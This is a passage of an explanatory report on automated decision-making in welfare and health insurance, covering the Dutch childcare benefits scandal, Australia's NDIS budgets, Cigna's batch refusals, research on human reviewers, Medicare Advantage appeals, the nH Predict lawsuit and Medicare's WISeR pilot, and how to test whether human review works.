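Officials believed that the law left them no choice, and for years the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, agreed. In October 2019 it reversed its position and held that the same law allowed the tax office to set the repayment in proportion to the fault. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the tax office, had already advised in 2017 that the office had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them, but her superiors did not act on the advice.

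The more recent *Unsafe Social Welfare Systems* (Enbergs, Nouws and Dobbe, 2025) treats the scandal as a failure of the whole system. It applies a method that safety engineers use on software-controlled machinery and identifies three familiar kinds of fault, one of which was poor coordination. Several divisions entered warnings about people in the same database under different standards, and caseworkers couldn't see who had entered, changed or acted on a warning.

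The tax office's risk models were also part of a feedback loop. The office kept a monitoring list of people it suspected of fraud or gross negligence, and the models flagged any new signal about someone on the list and passed it to a caseworker. Until 2019, the office also used the list to train and test the models. People stayed on the list for 4.8 years on average.

The loop can make equally careful parents look very different. Suppose an official has a one in five chance of finding a paperwork fault when checking any parent's file. If the office checks 5 per cent of ordinary parents each year, it will find a fault in about 5 per cent of them over five years. If it checks everyone on the list every year, it will find a fault in about 67 per cent of them. A model trained on these records would treat the listed parents as about fourteen times as risky, although all the parents made mistakes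 equally often.

The last fault was a misunderstanding of the mark "1x1", which the office gave to some people who had unknowingly filed a faulty return. It meant that a caseworker should look further, but staff at the debt collection centre had been misinformed and thought it meant proven fraud, so they denied these people a personal payment plan. The staff had discretion over repayment but, because of this mistake, did not use it for the people who needed it.

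This analysis explains why removing nationality from the model would not have been enough, since families would still have faced full repayment and the monitoring list. However, Enbergs and colleagues applied the method to a disaster whose causes investigators had already uncovered, so it remains unproven as a way to spot future disasters.

Blokker counts more than 35,000 affected parents, some of whom had to repay tens of thousands of euros over a clerical error. A parliamentary report called the affair an "unprecedented injustice", and Mark Rutte's government resigned over it in January 2021. The state promised each recognised victim at least €30,000. About 69,000 parents applied, and by 2025 the state had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims. The cost has grown from early estimates of a few hundred million euros to several billion.

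In 2020 parliament added a clause to the benefits law that lets the tax office depart from the rules when they would cause serious hardship. This was more useful to the parents than the court judgment of February 2020 that stopped SyRI, a separate system that linked government databases to find welfare fraud in poorer neighbourhoods. Accounts of the scandal often mention the SyRI judgment, and Blokker discusses the two together.

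### Computer-generated disability budgets in Australia

The National Disability Insurance Scheme (NDIS) spends more than A$50 billion a year on support for Australians with permanent and significant disabilities. Under its older method, staff work out with each person which supports are reasonable and necessary. In September 2025 the government announced that an assessor would instead interview each person using a questionnaire called I-CAN, and that the answers would generate the person's budget.

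The agency's staff would have lost the power to amend that budget, according to a Guardian report cited by Brennan and colleagues. An assessor who thought the result was wrong could only ask for a new assessment with different inputs. An agency spokesperson said that I-CAN was "not an automated system" because trained assessors would conduct the interviews. Brennan and colleagues reply that a person's involvement makes a process less automated only if the person has real power over the outcome.

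The people affected would also have lost much of their protection on appeal. The Administrative Review Tribunal can normally replace an official's decision with its own. But the government's consultation papers treated the assessment as an input to the plan, not as a decision, so the tribunal would be unable to change the budget and could only order another assessment. If a man has severe seizures two nights a month and the questionnaire asks about a typical day, the second assessment would ask him the same question.

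The agency has a serious case for the change. NDIS's *a new way of planning* promises that budgets will be fairer and more consistent, and that a person will approve every plan. If different planners give two people with the same needs very different amounts, one of them loses out and will probably never find out. A standard interview also helps those who can't afford specialist reports. But the agency could have consistency and still let staff change a budget, if they recorded their reasons and a second person checked them. The government also wants to hold the scheme's annual growth to 5 or 6 per cent, and fixed budgets are easier to control.

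A bill to overhaul the scheme passed Parliament on 19 August 2026, and the Governor-General signed it the next day (NDIS, 2026). The law allows computer programs to make administrative decisions. The *Revised Explanatory Memorandum* (Parliament of Australia, 2026), which the government issued while the bill was before Parliament, describes how this is meant to work.

The agency's chief executive must authorise each use in writing. Programs may make decisions that involve judgement, but only by following published rules that tie particular facts to a particular result. For example, a program could approve a cheap piece of equipment that is on an approved list and fits the person's plan. Cases that do not match the listed facts go to a person. Notices must identify decisions made by a computer program.

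The bill listed four sections of the scheme's law for automation, three existing ones and one that it added. Most concern payment claims. The agency handles more than 660,000 claims a day and could not process them by hand. The bill left out the sections on the new budgets because the government had not settled how the process would work. The minister can add them to the list later through an instrument that Parliament may strike down.

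Brennan and colleagues, writing about the bill in May, expected a bottleneck in correcting mistakes. The chief executive could replace a program's decision with a better one but could not delegate that power. If one claim in 10,000 went wrong, the chief executive would have 66 mistakes to correct each day, which would take eleven hours at ten minutes each. They also feared that nobody could review these decisions internally, since the law stops officials reviewing their own decisions and treats the program's decisions as the chief executive's. The revised memorandum describes a clause that lets the chief executive review them anyway, and it keeps existing rights to go to the tribunal. The agency must also report each year on the cases in which the chief executive replaced a program's decision, so outsiders will be able to track the number.

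The new planning was due in mid-2026 but will now be phased in from 1 April 2027, according to *What's changing with the NDIS and when?*, a guide from CYDA, an organisation for disabled children and young people. The Department of Health's *NDIS Rules*, a summary of an earlier consultation, records that people wanted reports to reflect hard days as well as ordinary ones, and that some feared standard tools would replace health professionals' evidence. The department's *New Framework Planning Rules* (2026) opened a further consultation in August on the assessment, the budget method and changes to plans. An assessor should check whether the final rules allow staff to change a generated budget, and whether they allow the tribunal to do so.

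### A doctor's signature every 1.2 seconds

Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna had full power to reject or approve a claim. In March 2023 the non-profit news organisation ProPublica reported that they had refused more than 300,000 claims over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Software compared the test or treatment with the patient's diagnosis and set aside claims that did not match Cigna's list. A doctor then signed the refusals in batches. A former Cigna doctor told ProPublica that submitting fifty took about ten seconds.

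At that speed, doctors spent a total of 100 hours on the refusals. Spending five minutes on each would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 72 doctors working full time for the two months, and the system was worth having because it saved that time.

Cigna answered that the software was simple sorting technology and not AI, that it was used for low-cost tests and procedures, and that patients had already been treated when the review took place. Nobody therefore went without care as a result of these refusals, though some patients got a bill. Where a claim form shows a test that the plan never covers for that diagnosis, a doctor may learn nothing by opening the file. But the insurer should then call the decision an automatic refusal, because a doctor's name on the letter implies that a doctor considered the case and may discourage the patient from disputing the refusal.

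### Do reviewers catch the machine's mistakes?

Cigna's doctors barely looked. Researchers have also tested people who do look, and many of them still miss mistakes.

In a 2025 experiment for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some got advice from a system that discriminated and others from one that the researchers had made fair. The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination.

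Reviewers also do worse when disagreeing takes more effort. In *Bias in the Loop*, Jacob Beck and colleagues (2025) gave 2,784 participants an image-labelling task with AI suggestions to check. Those who had to correct each error they flagged engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions than those who only had to flag it. Participants who were sceptical of AI found more errors than those who liked it. Reviewing a benefit claim is not much like labelling an image, but many offices similarly let staff accept a recommendation with one click and require them to fill in a form to reject it.

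Training in AI may not be enough either. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues (2025) asked 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a course on using AI to diagnose written cases with advice from a language model. For half the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six pieces of advice. Those doctors scored 73 per cent on average, against 85 per cent for the others. The sample is small. Today's models make fewer such errors, but their rarity might make them harder to spot.

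In an older experiment by Sele and Chugunova, 292 people made predictions with an algorithm's help. They adjusted its worst recommendations less often than its better ones. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) cites this result as a reason to doubt that reviewers correct the errors they are meant to correct.

Other evidence suggests that people don't simply obey algorithms. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested 1,345 Dutch civil servants shortly after the childcare scandal and found no sign that they trusted an algorithm more than a human expert who gave the same advice. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that judges who saw a risk tool's recommendation departed from it 30 per cent of the time. In one laboratory study it covers, algorithmic advice changed only 7 per cent of people's predictions.

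The value of an override therefore depends on whether people depart from the machine in the right cases. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang studied American judges who overrode an algorithm's advice on bail. About 90 per cent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and most of these did no better than chance. The other 10 per cent did better than the algorithm. This is the strongest evidence against giving everyone an override, but the judges had the narrow task of predicting whether a defendant would misbehave if released. Irena's clerk doesn't have to predict anything, only read a lease that the system never saw.

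The evidence is also limited because most research on oversight uses artificial checking tasks or is purely conceptual, according to *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of software developers. Habits can change with time too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a Kentucky study in which judges at first adjusted to a risk tool's recommendations, then drifted back to their earlier habits. A test in a service's first month may therefore be a poor guide to how people will use it in its second year.

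Even excellent reviewers can correct only the cases they receive. *Beyond accuracy* (2026), which reports an exploratory test of one AI model on one task, notes that oversight depends partly on which outputs reach reviewers. Suppose a system makes 100,000 decisions, 5,000 of them wrong, and sends people the 10,000 it rates as least certain. If those include 2,000 of the errors and reviewers catch half, they will correct 1,000. The other 4,000 errors will go out unchanged, even though the provider can truthfully say that people review uncertain cases.

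### Whether AI hollows out institutions

Experiments test one decision at a time. In *How AI Destroys Institutions*, a draft posted in December 2025, the American law professors Woodrow Hartzog and Jessica Silbey argue more broadly that AI damages courts, universities, the press and similar institutions even when it works as intended.

One argument is, roughly, that an institution is a set of roles and shared rules that people keep going by working together. It stays useful because those people know their subject, argue about hard cases and change rules that stop working. On this view, AI weakens expertise, because people who hand over a task stop practising it. It cuts decisions short, because an output arrives finished and nobody has to argue for it. It also isolates people, because they consult the system instead of each other. A clerk who accepts an unusual lease can help more than one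 applicant, because if she mentions it to a colleague and several such leases turn up, the office may change its rule. If no clerk handles the leases, the office doesn't learn that its rule is wrong.

There is some evidence for the loss of skill. A 2025 study of four Polish clinics in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* compared 1,443 colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI, some before and some after their clinics began using it for other patients. The share in which they found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28 to 22 per cent. The study was observational, so something else may have caused the fall.

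The argument is weaker as a general law because it mostly infers the effects of AI systems from their features, with some examples, and doesn't compare institutions that adopted AI with similar ones that didn't. Paper forms and rulebooks also cut decisions short, and the student grant system that Bovens and Zouridis described in 2002 had already taken judgement away from clerks. Institutions that don't listen to their staff can fail without AI too. In the Dutch scandal, judges and officials upheld full repayment without relying on a computer, and the institution ignored its own lawyer. Robodebt also continued after staff had objected.

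Using AI does not have to cause this damage. A language model can flag Irena's letter as unusual and send it to someone with the power to decide. It can also count how many similar letters arrived that month, which busy clerks rarely do. Whether an office uses AI like this depends on what its managers want, and many of them want fewer exceptions. Hartzog and Silbey could reply that this is their point. Their claim would be easier to judge if offices recorded how many exceptions staff made before and after adopting AI.

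### Laws that require a person

Article 22 of the GDPR generally forbids decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect someone, unless a contract, a statute or the person's explicit consent allows them. Even then, the person can usually ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Regulators' guidance requires a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the result, so a token signature doesn't count. Since the SCHUFA ruling, the article also covers credit scores that lenders rely on heavily.

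The UK has moved from forbidding significant, fully automated decisions to allowing most of them with safeguards. Under its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose rules on this took effect in February 2026, organisations may make significant decisions without "meaningful human involvement", except in most cases that use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about these decisions, let them respond and provide human intervention if they ask. The government can define meaningful involvement further by regulation.

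Several US states have passed narrower laws for health insurers, partly in response to reports like the one on Cigna.

| Law | What triggers it | What the person gets | Main gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 | A decision by software alone with serious effects | Human intervention and a chance to contest | Does not apply if a person took a real part, however hurried |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | A significant decision without meaningful human involvement | The same, plus notice of the decision | Help usually comes after the refusal, and only on request |
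| California SB 1120 | A health insurer refuses, delays or changes care as medically unnecessary | A decision by a qualified clinician | Sets no minimum time |
| Arizona HB 2175 | A health insurer refuses a claim or prior authorization as medically unnecessary | A medical director who reviews the case individually and uses independent judgement | Independence is hard to prove from outside |
| Texas SB 815 | A health insurer's reviewer makes an adverse decision | No automated system may make it, even in part | Still allows AI for administrative support and fraud detection |

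These laws might not have helped Irena. She got a human review when she appealed, but the reviewer read the register and confirmed the refusal. A right to human review lets someone correct a mistake in applying the rule. To accept the lease, the reviewer would also need the power to depart from the rule, like the one the Dutch hardship clause gives.

Ben Green, a scholar of technology and public policy, examined 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and concluded in 2022 that people mostly can't provide the oversight these policies require. He warned that such rules can make a bad system look acceptable and shift blame to the reviewer. He proposed requiring agencies to show that their oversight works before using the system.

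### What to measure

The quickest check is the time available per case. Suppose an office has 12 reviewers who each spend 120 hours a month on reviews, and 28,800 refusals a month to get through:

12 × 120 × 60 ÷ 28,800 = 3 minutes per refusal

The assessor can then pick ten files and time a proper reading of each. If that takes 15 minutes per file, the office doesn't have the staff for the review it advertises. Logs of when reviewers open and close each file are better evidence, because a doctor who signs fifty at once may not show up in an average.

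The share of results that reviewers change is just as easy to get but harder to interpret. When the auditors redid the allowance office's refusals, they found that 15 per cent were wrong. If reviewers there changed 1 per cent of refusals, they could have caught at most one wrongful refusal in fifteen. In an office that hardly ever made mistakes, 1 per cent could be about right.

The assessor can resolve this by planting known errors. The assessor takes 60 old cases whose correct result is certain, gives each a wrong refusal, mixes them into the reviewers' normal work over a few weeks, and withdraws them before any letter goes out. The reviewers should know that such tests happen but not which cases are tests. An example with three imaginary offices shows why the other figures aren't enough.

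| Office | Minutes per refusal | Refusals changed | Planted errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 1% | 3 of 60 |
| B | 9 | 1% | 48 of 60 |
| C | 9 | 8% | 24 of 60 |

Offices A and B change the same share of refusals, but A's reviewers uphold almost any refusal, while B's system seems to make few mistakes. Office C's reviewers look the most active but still miss more than half of the planted errors. With 60 planted cases, their true catch rate is probably between 29 and 53 per cent. Some of the planted cases should be like Irena's, where the record supports the refusal and only a document outside it shows that the refusal is unfair.

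Finally, the assessor should find out what happens to staff who change results. In November 2023 the health news site STAT reported that managers at NaviHealth, owned by the insurer UnitedHealth, had told staff to keep patients' stays in nursing homes within 1 per cent of the length an algorithm predicted, and that employees who strayed from the target risked discipline or dismissal. UnitedHealth said that the algorithm was only a guide and did not decide coverage. Staff under such a target are formally allowed to disagree with the algorithm but will rarely do so.

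An assessor is unlikely to find such a rule written down, but can privately ask ten reviewers to describe the last result they changed, how long it took and what their manager said about it. The assessor can also compare the performance ratings of reviewers who change the most results with those of reviewers who change the fewest, after allowing for the kinds of case they handle. If several of the ten can't remember changing anything, the office's right to human review probably offers little protection.

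## Who gains from a refusal, and whether appeals correct it

Managers who discipline staff for disagreeing with an algorithm usually have a reason, and in health insurance it is often money. An insurer that refuses to pay for a treatment keeps what the treatment would have cost. An appeal can take that gain away, so an assessor needs to know who profits from a refusal, how many of the people refused appeal, and how many of those who didn't appeal should have. The best evidence comes from the United States, where federal auditors have counted the appeals.

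### Why refusing pays when few people appeal

Prior authorization starts when a doctor sends the insurer the diagnosis, the proposed treatment and some medical notes. The insurer or its contractor compares these with the insurer's coverage rules, then approves the request, refuses it or asks for more documents. The patient or the doctor can appeal a refusal to the insurer and, if that fails, to an outside reviewer.

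Insurers have good reasons to check treatments. A doctor who is paid for each injection earns more by giving more of them, and some treatments do nothing for the patient or cause harm. Yaver (2026) makes this argument in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden?* before criticising Medicare's response to it.

A fixed payment creates the opposite incentive. In Medicare Advantage, the private version of Medicare, the government pays an insurer a set amount each month for each member, and the insurer pays for the care. Ruth, an imaginary member, is 82 and in hospital with a broken hip. Her doctors want her to spend three weeks in a skilled nursing facility, which provides nursing and physiotherapy to people recovering from an illness or operation. The stay would cost her insurer $9,000 more than sending her home with a visiting therapist. The insurer's average gain from refusing requests like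 hers is:

gain per refusal = S × (1 − a × o) − a × c

Here S is the amount saved if the refusal stands, a is the share of refusals that people appeal, o is the overturn rate, and c is the cost of handling an appeal. Suppose an appeal costs $500 to handle. If 18 per cent of refused patients appeal and 95 per cent of them win, the insurer gains $7,371 per refusal. If all of them appealed and the same share won, it would lose $50 per refusal. The refusals are equally bad in both cases, and only the number of people who appeal differs.

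An insurer can come to favor refusals without anyone there intending it. A manager who compares two contractors by how much each saves will prefer the one that refuses more care, and will see few complaints about it. An insurer that refuses too much may lose members or attract regulators, which gives it some reason to hold back. But patients usually learn how their insurer handles an injury such as a broken hip only after they have one.

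AI makes it cheaper to review a request. It makes no sense to spend $50 on a nurse's review of a $40 test, but if software can do the review for a few cents, checking every test becomes worthwhile. Cigna's batches of refusals, signed at 1.2 seconds each, were mostly for low-cost items like this. The same software can also approve a clear case in seconds, so patients with simple requests may well gain.

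### What the inspector general found

In June 2026 the inspector general of the US health department published two reports on requests for care after a hospital stay. One, HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026), is about skilled nursing facilities like Ruth's. It covers 19 insurers with 29.3 million members, about 86 per cent of everyone in Medicare Advantage, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026).

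The insurers refused 12 per cent of requests for admission. Patients and their doctors or hospitals appealed 18 per cent of the refusals, and the insurers reversed 95 per cent of those appealed. The refusal rate ranged from 0.4 per cent at one insurer to 23 per cent at another. Insurers and their contractors refused 40 per cent of requests from people already living in a nursing home, compared with 11 per cent for everyone else. The data cover only June 2024, two years before publication, and may not reflect what the insurers' current systems do.

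Half of all requests went through UnitedHealth's subsidiary naviHealth, which also works for other insurers. It refused 14 per cent, while insurers that did their own reviews refused 11 per cent and other contractors 9 per cent. Insurers reversed 97 per cent of naviHealth's refusals that were appealed, and UnitedHealth reversed 99.7 per cent of its own, according to *Feds shed light on Medicare Advantage post-acute care denials*, in Becker's.

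The other report, HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*, covers two more intensive kinds of care. Insurers reversed 43 per cent of appealed refusals for rehabilitation hospitals and 36 per cent for long-term hospitals, compared with 95 per cent for nursing facilities. A lower overturn rate can still accompany more wrongful refusals if the refusal rate is high enough. Becker's reports that naviHealth refused 68 per cent of rehabilitation requests. If 43 per cent of those refusals were wrong, whether or not anyone appealed, 29 of every 100 patients who asked would have been wrongly refused. For nursing facilities, the figure would be 13 if 95 per cent of the 14 refusals per 100 requests were wrong.

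The inspector general's summaries do not attribute any of the refusals to an algorithm, but they raise concerns about the training and supervision of contractors. The link to AI comes from LeadingAge's *New OIG Findings Underscore Barriers to SNF Care in Medicare Advantage* (2026), which blames naviHealth's algorithm for getting decisions wrong so often. LeadingAge is an association of non-profit providers of care for older people, which earn money from admissions. Its explanation could be right, but incomplete paperwork or badly trained reviewers would produce the same figures.

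Winning an appeal does not restore the lost time. LeadingAge reports that decisions took six days on average and that 17 per cent took ten days or more. Patients usually wait in hospital, where extra days raise the risk of infections and falls, according to HealthDay's *UnitedHealth, Humana and CVS Denied Post-Hospital Care* (2026). Medicare Advantage insurers often pay a hospital a fixed sum per admission, so the hospital may bear the cost of those days and the insurer has little reason to hurry.

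### What the appeals left uncorrected

At the inspector general's rates, insurers refuse 12,000 of every 100,000 requests, and people appeal 2,160 of those refusals. Insurers reverse 2,052 of the appealed refusals and uphold 108. Nobody appeals the other 9,840, so nobody checks whether they were correct.

The share of wrongful refusals that appeals corrected depends almost entirely on those 9,840. The table counts every reversed refusal as wrong and every upheld one as right.

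| Share of untested refusals that were wrong | Wrongful refusals nobody appealed | All wrongful refusals | Share corrected by appeals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 984 | 3,036 | 68% |
| 20% | 1,968 | 4,020 | 51% |
| 50% | 4,920 | 6,972 | 29% |
| 95% | 9,348 | 11,400 | 18% |

The last row would hold if people appealed at random. They probably don't, because a family with a strong case, or a hospital that knows the insurer's habits, is more likely to try, which makes the top rows more plausible. But many people fail to appeal because they are ill, confused or alone, or because nobody at the hospital had time, and none of this makes their cases weaker. We can't tell from the overturn rate alone which row is closest to the truth.

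The 2,052 may also be too high. A reviewer who refuses because a document is missing, then approves once the hospital sends it, followed the rules both times, though the patient still waited. In Medicare Advantage, an insurer that upholds its own refusal must also send the case to an independent reviewer, so it may concede a doubtful case to avoid doing so. Neither explanation does much to justify a process in which insurers reverse 19 in 20 refusals on appeal.

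An assessor could settle most of this cheaply with the method the auditors used for the allowance office. They would draw 400 of the 9,840 untested refusals at random and have clinicians who don't know the outcome decide them again. If 80 proved wrong, the true share of errors among the untested refusals would probably be between 16 and 24 per cent, and appeals would have corrected between 46 and 57 per cent of all wrong refusals. According to LeadingAge, the inspector general plans an in-depth review of a sample of case files, which may provide such a figure.

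An insurer's own review can easily leave out its refusals. In November 2026 UnitedHealth published an audit of how it writes the medical policies that guide its decisions, and reported minor problems. *UnitedHealth audit of insurer policies ducks question of denials* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) points out that the audit did not examine how the company applies those policies to patients. Ruth's insurer could have an excellent written policy on hip fractures and still refuse her.

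### The nH Predict lawsuit

naviHealth's algorithm, nH Predict, compares a patient with records of earlier patients and estimates how long she will need care. In 2023 Ross and Herman, reporters at STAT, described what this meant for Frances Walter, an 85-year-old in Wisconsin with a shattered shoulder. The algorithm estimated that she would need 16.6 days in a nursing facility, and her insurer stopped paying on the 17th. She could not yet dress herself or use the toilet without help. She spent her savings on the care, and more than a year passed before a federal judge ruled that the insurer owed her the money. naviHealth told the reporters that it does not use the tool to make coverage decisions, only to inform families and care providers about what the patient may need.

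In November 2023 the families of two deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota. They allege that the company used nH Predict to override doctors, knew that it was wrong in 90 per cent of cases, and counted on almost nobody appealing. In February 2025 the judge dismissed several claims but let those for breach of contract proceed. Class actions of this kind were still in the courts in May 2026, according to *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a review by the health policy research organisation KFF. No court has ruled on whether the central allegation is true.

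| Point | Status |
|---|---|
| nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care | Undisputed |
| UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after hospital rose from 8.7% to 22.7% between 2019 and 2022 | Finding of a US Senate subcommittee |
| The algorithm caused the rise | Alleged; the rise coincided with its use |
| Insurers reversed 97% of naviHealth's appealed refusals of admission | Finding of the inspector general, for June 2024 |
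| 90% of nH Predict's decisions are wrong | Alleged; the figure is an overturn rate |

The subcommittee's figures appear in a news report quoted in testimony to the North Dakota Legislature (2025). According to that report, UnitedHealth's refusals for skilled nursing homes rose ninefold over the same period.

The alleged 90 per cent error rate covers only refusals that somebody appealed, and the families say appeals involve about 0.2 per cent of patients. A group that small could be very unlike the rest, so the figure is almost no guide to how often the other refusals were wrong.

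The inspector general's findings are also only partly relevant to this lawsuit, because they cover requests to admit a patient, while the main complaint about nH Predict is that it ended stays too early. LeadingAge notes that nursing facilities typically have to send two to four further requests during a stay, and the report did not look at those. The appeal rate for them may be quite different, because a patient facing the end of a stay has perhaps two days to decide whether to appeal, pay or leave.

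### Medicare's WISeR pilot

Outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the insurers' refusals comes from software. The WISeR pilot (the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction Model) is more open, because the government designed it and published its terms for paying the companies that do the reviewing.

WISeR applies to traditional Medicare, which pays doctors for each service and has rarely required them to get permission before treating a patient. In 2023 prior authorization covered less than 1 per cent of the program's spending on outpatient services and equipment, according to Ohio State University's *New Medicare coverage model broadens prior authorization requirements*. The pilot began in January 2026 in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, and is due to run until the end of 2031. It covers about a dozen kinds of treatment that the government considers prone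 to fraud or overuse, such as steroid injections into the spine, electrical nerve stimulators and skin substitutes for wounds.

A technology company reviews the requests in each state. A doctor can ask the company for approval before treatment, normally getting an answer within three days, or can treat the patient first and have the company review the claim before Medicare pays. The contractor that pays Medicare's bills must follow the company's decision either way. Medicare previously reviewed only a small share of claims before paying them.

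The companies get a percentage of the money Medicare saves when they refuse a request. Suppose an injection costs $300 and the company's share is 10 per cent. A refusal that stands earns it $30, and an approval earns it nothing. Medicare pays its ordinary contractors the cost of the review whatever they decide.

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, has built in protections against this risk and lists them in its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. A clinician must review every refusal. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like, and the company bears the cost of each new review but gets paid only once per patient. CMS audits decisions, cuts the pay of companies that make inaccurate ones, and can expel them. A company also loses its payment if someone successfully appeals a refused claim. CMS argues that the pilot does not change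 what Medicare covers, excludes emergencies, and spares patients procedures that could cause pain, bleeding or infection for no benefit. It also plans to exempt doctors whose requests are nearly always approved.

These rules are probably stronger than those in the insurers' own contracts, but the appeals rule has a gap. A patient can appeal only a refused claim, and there is no claim until someone has provided the treatment. A woman whose doctor can't get approval must therefore have the injection and risk paying for it before she can appeal. If she goes without, she has nothing to appeal, and the company can still be paid for the saving. Only the audits can catch her case, and only if they include refused requests that nobody pursued.

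The required clinician is a real protection if the clinician has enough time, and experiments on human reviewers give reason to check. Early figures from Texas are somewhat encouraging. The company there approved 62 per cent of requests at first and 84 per cent after a physician reviewed the rest, according to Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS’s WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination* (2026), citing the Washington Post. The physician therefore approved 22 of every 38 requests that failed the first pass. This means the physician was clearly doing more than signing off on refusals, but also that the first pass must have been a poor guide to which requests to refuse.

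That left 16 per cent of requests refused, compared with less than 10 per cent at many Medicare Advantage insurers. The comparison is a bit unfair to WISeR, because CMS chose treatments it already suspected doctors of overusing, so one would expect a higher refusal rate. The Texas figures also cover only the first weeks in one state.

### Warning letters and waiting times

The launch went badly. Hanson (2026), in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*, describes letters that CMS sent to four of the six companies between January and March. In February, CMS told Genzeon, the company for New Jersey, that 459 cases were still awaiting a decision letter, some of them for 23 days. Later that month, CMS learned that Zyter, in Arizona, had sent no decision letters at all. Innovaccer, in Ohio, missed both the original and extended deadlines for opening its online portal, and CMS threatened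 to withhold its pay. The most serious letter for patients went to Virtix Health, in Washington State. CMS wrote that some of the company's decision letters were empty or incomplete, and that its pattern of refusals made CMS doubt it was following the rules.

Genzeon took full responsibility and said it had mostly fixed the causes of its backlog. Zyter blamed a rushed start and said the faults were technical and had not affected its clinical reviews. The letters show that CMS was watching, but not how many patients went without care they needed.

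The public has the letters only because the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, sued for them. It published about 1,000 pages in September 2026 and over 800 more in October. The group read the September pages as evidence of "widespread delays and denials of care" (Cohen (2026), *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare’s AI Prior Authorization Experiment*). It campaigns against this kind of automation, so its summary needs checking against the records.

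Waiting times are easier to measure. In April, 16 hospitals surveyed by the Washington State Hospital Association reported that approval alone was taking four to eight weeks for procedures they used to complete in about two. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) describes Bill Curry, an Oklahoma cattle farmer who drives two and a half hours each way for a spinal injection every quarter. He made the trip in February, learned that he now needed approval, and had to come back about a month later. He spent ten hours on the road for one injection, and the pilot's statistics would not show a refusal.

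CMS made one concession in April. It postponed two of the planned treatments, including deep brain stimulation for tremor and Parkinson's disease, to allow more time to prepare.

### Did patients lose care they needed?

The health policy researchers Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett published the first study of the pilot's effects in the medical journal JAMA on 26 October 2026. They used electronic health records to compare the six pilot states with other states over the pilot's first six months. Levin-Scherz (2026) summarises the results in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*. Relative to other states, use of spinal steroid injections fell by about 15 per cent and use of the other targeted treatments by about 20 per cent. Use of treatments outside the pilot did not change significantly.

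As a check, the study also looked at treatments that were on CMS's original list but never became part of the pilot. Their use fell by 2 per cent in the pilot states and rose by 5 per cent elsewhere. This difference was not statistically significant, but a small part of the main effect may have had another cause. The records also include patients with other kinds of insurance, whom WISeR doesn't cover, so the fall in the pilot's treatments among Medicare patients was probably larger than the study found.

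Prior authorization evidently reduced the number of procedures. The study could not show whether the missing procedures would have helped anyone, because it counted treatments and did not measure how patients fared. Suppose 1,000 fewer people had a spinal injection. The count would be the same whether the pilot had saved Medicare money by sparing them all a useless injection or had denied 200 of them an injection that would have let them walk to the shops.

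Delay could also account for some of the effect. If every patient began waiting four weeks longer in January, about four weeks' worth of procedures would slip past the end of June. The six-month total would fall by about 15 per cent even if nobody lost any care for good. Most of that fall would appear in the first quarter, and Neprash and Barnett found that the effect faded in the second. Delay probably doesn't explain everything, since doctors could treat first and risk not being paid, and the evidence of long waits comes from a survey in one state. The effect may also have faded because doctors learned what to write in their requests.

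To find out whether patients were worse off, researchers would need to follow the people whose requests failed and compare their pain, use of painkillers and emergency visits with those of similar patients in other states. CMS could get a quicker answer by having independent specialists reassess a random sample of refused requests.

### What Congress and its auditor did

In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, issued a legal decision on the pilot, *Applicability of the Congressional Review Act*. It concluded that CMS had in effect transferred decisions on these claims to the companies, and that the companies' technology and pay could change the outcomes. The GAO therefore found that CMS should have submitted the pilot to Congress before starting it. The health department had argued that its notice was only guidance and did not change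 patients' or doctors' rights. The GAO replied that doctors in the six states had no real way to opt out. The GAO also called the pilot's actual effect on coverage unclear, so the decision does not prove that claims were wrongly refused.

The decision allowed the pilot's opponents in the Senate to seek a quick vote on repeal. They lost in July by 46 votes to 50, in a split along party lines (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). A month earlier, however, the Republican-led House Appropriations Committee had voted to cut off the pilot's money (Olsen, 2026, *House committee takes step toward blocking Medicare AI prior authorization pilot*). The spending bill containing that cut stalled, and Congress instead passed a temporary law, expiring on 11 December 2026, that kept the pilot going. As of 5 December, Congress had not decided what would replace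 that law, and Democrats take control of both chambers on 3 January.

### Laws that limit refusals by AI

States have acted faster than Congress. Four passed laws in 2025 against insurers using AI to refuse care, according to the Kansas Legislative Research Department's *Briefing Book 2026* (2026), and by April 2026 nine had laws on AI in coverage decisions, according to Digital Health Insights (2026). Seven states set new rules in 2026. Most take effect on 1 January 2027, but those in Illinois start in 2028, according to RISE's *AI health insurance laws* (2026).

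The most common requirement is that a clinician decide on refusals, as in the California, Arizona and Texas laws. KFF reports that some states go further. Utah makes insurers disclose that they use AI, California requires them to assess and revise their tools periodically for accuracy, and the Texas insurance commissioner may inspect the tools at any time.

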